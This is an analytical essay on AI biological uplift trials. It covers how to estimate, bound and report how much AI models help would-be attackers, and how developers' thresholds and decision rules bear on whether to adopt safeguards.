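Six comparisons are enough to estimate the effects of six features only if none of the features interact. Allowing for interactions between pairs adds 15 terms, for 21 in all, so at least 15 combinations of terms would remain undetermined. The trials also report results in different units, such as completed tasks, correct answers and graders' scores, which an analyst would have to convert to a common scale before comparing them.

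Some interactions between people's training and the setting are very plausible. For example, if experts are better than novices at noticing wrong answers, the effect of a person's training depends on how often the model is wrong. Boyarsky and colleagues' method allows interactions between features of the setting, but it assumes that the setting changes the effect by the same amount for everyone in a trial, so it would exclude cases where a better model helps beginners more than experts.

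The two physical trials involved only novices, and experts were tested only in writing. To estimate uplift for a trained person working in a laboratory, an analyst would have to assume that training changes uplift there as it does on paper, and existing estimates disagree even on whether training raises or lowers uplift. In the METR post, Righetti calls for researchers to begin piloting trials of experts now, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

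Researchers could make new comparisons within a single trial by randomly assigning volunteers in the same laboratory to work alone or in pairs, or to use an older or a newer model. Because everything else would be the same, the difference between the groups would show the effect of that one feature. Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. Researchers would still need more volunteers to make each comparison precise.

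### Newer models

The age of the models may be the most important difference between the laboratory trial and an attack today. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. Volunteers received two of them, but only in the last few weeks. Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period, so comparing their results with the laboratory trial's tells us almost nothing about what a newer model would do.

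In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the volunteers' conversations with AI to find out where things went wrong. They focused on the DNA task, the only individual task in which the AI arm did slightly worse. Before assembling anything, volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. This step is purely computational, so a language model ought to be good at it.

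In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the volunteers' notebooks that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used a wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given incorrect advice, and the researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

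If a newer model had led all 60 people to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm would have had roughly 25 successes among its 77 people, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. The uplift would have been about 14 points instead of −3. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been worse at the practical work. But it shows that people can fail a physical trial for reasons other than a lack of manual skill, and that better models could change the result with the same participants.

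The trial may also have understated how much the models of its time could help determined users. Of the volunteers with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture, although pictures can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Righetti adds that it can take months for others to build tools that make a model more useful. In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be in reality, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to carry out the whole process. The effect on uplift is unclear, because AI might help more or less with the parts that the trial left out.

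A change of model could alter the effect modifiers as well as the average. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the older models did much worse on poorly written questions. If newer models handle such questions well, skill with AI should matter less. If they also make fewer mistakes, the ability to recognise bad advice should matter less, and beginners could come to gain as much as trained people. An analyst who combined a new trial's average with the 0.68 and 0.57 from the 2025 trial would be assuming that the effect modifiers had not changed.

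## What can be decided when the estimate is a range?

AI companies and governments increasingly use uplift trials when deciding whether to release a model, according to Paskov and colleagues. If PhDs make up at most 10% of attackers and people with bachelor's degrees make up 10–50%, the gains in Righetti's scenario give an average uplift of 1.8 to 7.4 percentage points, a range that is enough to answer some questions but not others.

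### Matching a claim to one end of the range

| Claim | Evidence it needs | With a range of 1.8 to 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps some attackers | A gain in any one group that includes attackers | True |
| Average uplift is above a threshold | A lower bound above the threshold | True for 1 point, unsettled for 5 |
| Average uplift is below a threshold | An upper bound below the threshold | True for 10 points, unsettled for 5 |
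| AI has raised the total risk | Bounds on uplift, and limits on how the number of attackers has changed | Depends on the number of attackers |

Even a negative average uplift doesn't rule out that AI helps some attackers. Suppose AI raises a trained person's chance of success by 20 percentage points but lowers a beginner's by 3 because it gives bad advice. If one attacker in ten is trained and the rest are beginners, the average uplift is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 percentage points, even though the trained attackers gain 20.

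A trial can rule out danger only if the upper limit of its estimate is low. A finding of no significant difference is not enough, because the upper limit may still be high. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit for the main outcome was 6.9 points, so the result did not rule out a gain of 5 points.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. If a developer has to add safeguards only when the lower bound of the estimate is above 5 points, a small, uninformative trial helps it avoid them. Requiring safeguards unless the upper bound is below 5 points gives the developer a reason to pay for a better trial.

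Both leading US developers lean towards the stricter standard. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it activated its safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

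A developer who wants to rule out danger needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but tests tend to produce a lower bound. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test of what a model can do as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people may later find better ways to use the same model. The developer has to add a margin for those improvements, and the test does not show how large the margin should be.

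Whether total risk has risen depends on how many people try as well as on how much AI helps them. If the number of attackers changes from N₀ to N₁ and their average chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the change in the expected number of successes is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

If the mix of attackers stays the same, p₁ − p₀ is the average uplift, and the last term is the effect of more or fewer people trying. The total can therefore rise even if uplift is zero. For any mix within the limits, AI multiplies the chance of success in the laboratory by at least 2.7, so the number of successes would fall only if more than 63% of attackers stopped trying.

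The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. With Righetti's central intent rates, AI adds about 0.09 laboratory successes a year. If every intent rate were ten times higher, AI would add roughly one a year, and if every rate were ten times lower, roughly one a century.

### Naming the attacker by definition

Developers mostly avoid estimating the mix of attackers. Their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that require extra safeguards, instead name the kind of person a dangerous model would help:

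| Threshold | Who receives the help | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat |
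| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert" | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat |

(A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process without a human.)

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. But OpenAI seems to have kept using the old thresholds. In September it applied the 2025 definition of Critical to cyberattacks, and in November its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed High and Critical biological capabilities separately.

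Fixing the target population by definition has a large advantage because it gives researchers a claim they can test. They can measure how much AI helps people with STEM degrees without knowing what share of attackers have one. In Righetti's scenario, the uplift for this group is 10 points, whatever the mix of attackers.

Such a test can be small. Suppose a developer claims that AI raises STEM graduates' chance of success by less than 5 points. Uplift cannot exceed the success rate with AI, so showing that this rate is below 5% would be enough, without a control arm. If 59 graduates tried the task with AI and all failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, because a true rate of 5% would produce 59 failures in a row only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the true rate were 11%, as in Righetti's scenario, all 59 would fail only 0.1% of the time.

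The test would still assume exchangeability between graduates who volunteer and graduates who become attackers.

The developers' definitions also leave several choices to whoever designs the test. Neither company gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful", and neither says whether to measure the average gain across everyone with a basic technical background or the gain of those whom AI helps most. People with such a background range from biology graduates to programmers with no laboratory experience, so an estimate for this group still depends on an unknown mix of people, though a narrower one.

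Estimates of uplift also depend on what AI is compared with. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Uplift trials usually compare AI with today's internet. If the internet has become more useful to attackers since 2021, a trial would understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

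The main drawback of studying one fixed population is that the result doesn't cover anyone else. Suppose a model doubled the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs, from 20% to 40%, and helped nobody else. A trial of STEM graduates would correctly find no uplift. But with Righetti's other values, the expected number of successful attackers would rise by about 70%, because PhDs account for most of the successes that would happen without AI.

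Both companies' thresholds for experts concern new weapons. Neither these thresholds nor those for people with basic training seem to cover an expert who uses AI to produce a known virus. Anthropic's recommended safety argument covers individual users and small teams regardless of education, but it applies only once a model has reached the threshold for people with basic training.

Defining the attacker requires a judgement about which attackers matter, and developers revise that judgement. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Such revisions can improve a framework, but a model that passed before a revision may not pass after it.

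### Experts or novices?

Some people who work on biosecurity think it is a mistake to leave experts until later. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and may need help with only one step, so a model could become useful to experts long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. On this view, a trial that finds uplift among novices is a late warning. Past cases such as the anthrax letters also suggest that attackers may be trained people.

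The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. In Righetti's model there are about 1,500 people without a biology PhD for every person with one. Even if each PhD is much more likely to succeed, the larger group could produce more attacks. Multiplying the number of would-be attackers by their uplift and by their chance of overcoming the obstacles outside the laboratory gives:

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
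|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Uplift in points | 20 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Successful attackers added per year | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Share of those added | 19% | 62% | 19% |

On these figures, most of the added attackers have some technical training but are not experts, which is roughly the group OpenAI and Anthropic chose. The result depends on Righetti's assumption that PhDs are much more inclined to attack than other people. If every group had the same intent rate, PhDs would account for less than 2% of the added attackers. They would account for half if their intent rate were about 1.3 per million a year, which is still within Righetti's range, instead of 0.3.

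Recent evidence of misuse does not settle the matter. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. This is a reason to take trained people seriously, but it gives no rate for scientists or anyone else, and a company may notice advanced biology questions more easily than a beginner's. OpenAI has warned about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors.

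The number of attackers at each skill level also doesn't show who will benefit from AI first. Experts could benefit first even if novices eventually account for most of the added attacks. Whether they will is uncertain, because existing trials have produced conflicting results on whether training raises or lowers a person's uplift. Still, a developer that wants an early warning has good reason to test experts, even if it expects people with less training to cause most of the eventual harm.

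For OpenAI's newest models, whether they help novices already matters somewhat less in practice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models launched in November are rated High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI therefore already requires the safeguards tied to its novice threshold, and the open question is how close the models are to the expert threshold.

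### Whether to adopt a safeguard

Suppose a developer can add a safeguard that removes all uplift but also blocks legitimate questions from biologists. The developer judges blocking those questions to be as bad as 5 points of average uplift. The safeguard is then worth adding only if the true uplift is above 5 points, and the range of 1.8 to 7.4 includes values above and below 5.

The bounds alone cannot settle a policy decision. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that it also requires "a welfare criterion and a stance toward ambiguity". Here the welfare criterion is how many blocked questions are acceptable for a given reduction in uplift. The stance toward ambiguity is a rule for acting when several values are possible and nobody knows how likely each one is.

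One rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. With the safeguard, the loss is always 5. Without it, the loss could be as high as 7.4, so the safeguard is the better choice under this rule.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. Regret is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the best one, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

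| | Loss if uplift is 1.8 | Loss if uplift is 7.4 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 |
| Do without it | 1.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 − 5 = 2.4 |

Minimax regret does without the safeguard, because paying 5 to prevent 1.8 would be a bigger mistake than accepting 7.4 to save 5.

Under an expected-value rule, the developer adopts the safeguard if the expected uplift is above 5 points, which requires a probability distribution over the range. Righetti's intent rates give an expected uplift of 3.3 points, so the developer would not adopt the safeguard. Giving equal weight to the three expert positions described earlier raises the expected uplift to 5.2 points, so the developer would adopt it. The decision here depends on how the analyst combines the expert positions, even though expected value looks like the most precise of the three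 rules.

For any cost c, lower bound L and upper bound U, with c between L and U, the rules reduce to simple comparisons:

| Rule | Adopt the safeguard if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case loss | c is below U | 5 is below 7.4, so adopt |
| Minimax regret | c is below the midpoint, (L + U)/2 | 5 is above 4.6, so do without |
| Expected value | c is below the expected uplift | Depends on the distribution |

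Minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as an expected-value rule that treats every value in the range as equally likely, although it assumes no probabilities. It is also sensitive to both ends of the range, which makes it depend heavily on the assumptions behind them:

| Assumptions about the mix | Range of uplift | Regret if adopted | Regret if not | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
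| None | 0.9 to 20 | 4.1 | 15 | Adopt |
| PhDs are at most 10% | 0.9 to 11 | 4.1 | 6 | Adopt |
| Bachelors are also at most 50% | 0.9 to 7.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 | Do without |
| Bachelors are also at least 10% | 1.8 to 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | Do without |

Capping the share of people with bachelor's degrees at 50% reverses the minimax-regret decision, but 50% was only a round number. With a cap of 60%, the upper bound in the last row would be 8.3 points, and the minimax-regret choice would be to adopt the safeguard. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives the same answer in every row, but only because it depends solely on the upper bound, so a single implausible mix that sets the bound would determine the decision.

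A partial safeguard can do better than either option. If the developer could remove 43% of the uplift for 43% of the cost, its regret would be at most about 1.4 points, whether the true uplift was 1.8 or 7.4. Manski has argued for this kind of diversification when the better policy is unknown. But restricting 43% of accounts would not remove 43% of the uplift if attackers could open an unrestricted account.

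The example also assumes that attackers have no other model to use. If they could get 60% of the same uplift elsewhere, the safeguard would prevent only 0.7 to 3.0 points, and at a cost of 5 it would fail all three rules. OpenAI accounts for this by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions matter because several developers could each correctly decide that their own safeguard would achieve little, even though the safeguards together would achieve a lot.

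The amount of uplift a safeguard must prevent to be worth using depends on how many attackers there are. With Righetti's central estimate of 2.6 would-be attackers a year, 5 points of uplift corresponds to one additional laboratory success every seven or eight years. With a tenth as many attackers, preventing 5 points would prevent a tenth as many successes, so a safeguard that had needed to prevent 5 points would need to prevent 50, far above the top of the range.

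### Reporting the range openly

Manski argues for publishing ranges because readers who see only a single number can't tell how much of it came from data and how much from strong assumptions. Manski calls reporting such numbers *incredible certitude*. Publishing only a single number also moves part of the decision from the responsible official or company to the analyst, who may have chosen the assumptions for convenience.

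When several analysts do this, they can contradict each other with equal confidence. In the 1990s, RAND found that treating heavy users was the most cost-effective way for the United States to reduce cocaine use, while the Institute for Defense Analyses found strong support for intercepting the drug near its source. A national committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither study was a sound basis for policy. Estimates of uplift could easily conflict in the same way, with one analyst reporting 1.7 points and another 10.7 only because they disagree about who the attackers are.

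One objection to reporting a range is that readers will pick the end they like. A company that opposes a safeguard can accurately state that average uplift may be as low as 1.8 points, and a campaign group can just as accurately state that it may be as high as 7.4. A single estimate at least gives people a common starting point, and officials often want one.

People can pick the end of a range that suits them, but they can also pick among single estimates by choosing between analysts. Stating the mix of attackers that produces each end of a range makes selective reading easier to challenge, because critics can then ask anyone who quotes one end to defend that mix.

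This depends on studies publishing enough detail, and they often don't. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Published studies often leave out important details of their methods for safety reasons. But reporting the uplift for each broad group of attackers, and the share of attackers assumed to be in each group, would not reveal how to carry out the laboratory work, so the need to keep methods secret is a weak reason to withhold these figures.

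Publishing a range also lets readers wait for the result and then choose the decision rule that gives the answer they want. In the safeguard example, a developer who wanted to avoid the cost could adopt minimax regret, and a critic could insist on the worst case. Naming the rule, the threshold and the limits on the attacker mix before the trial begins would make this much harder.
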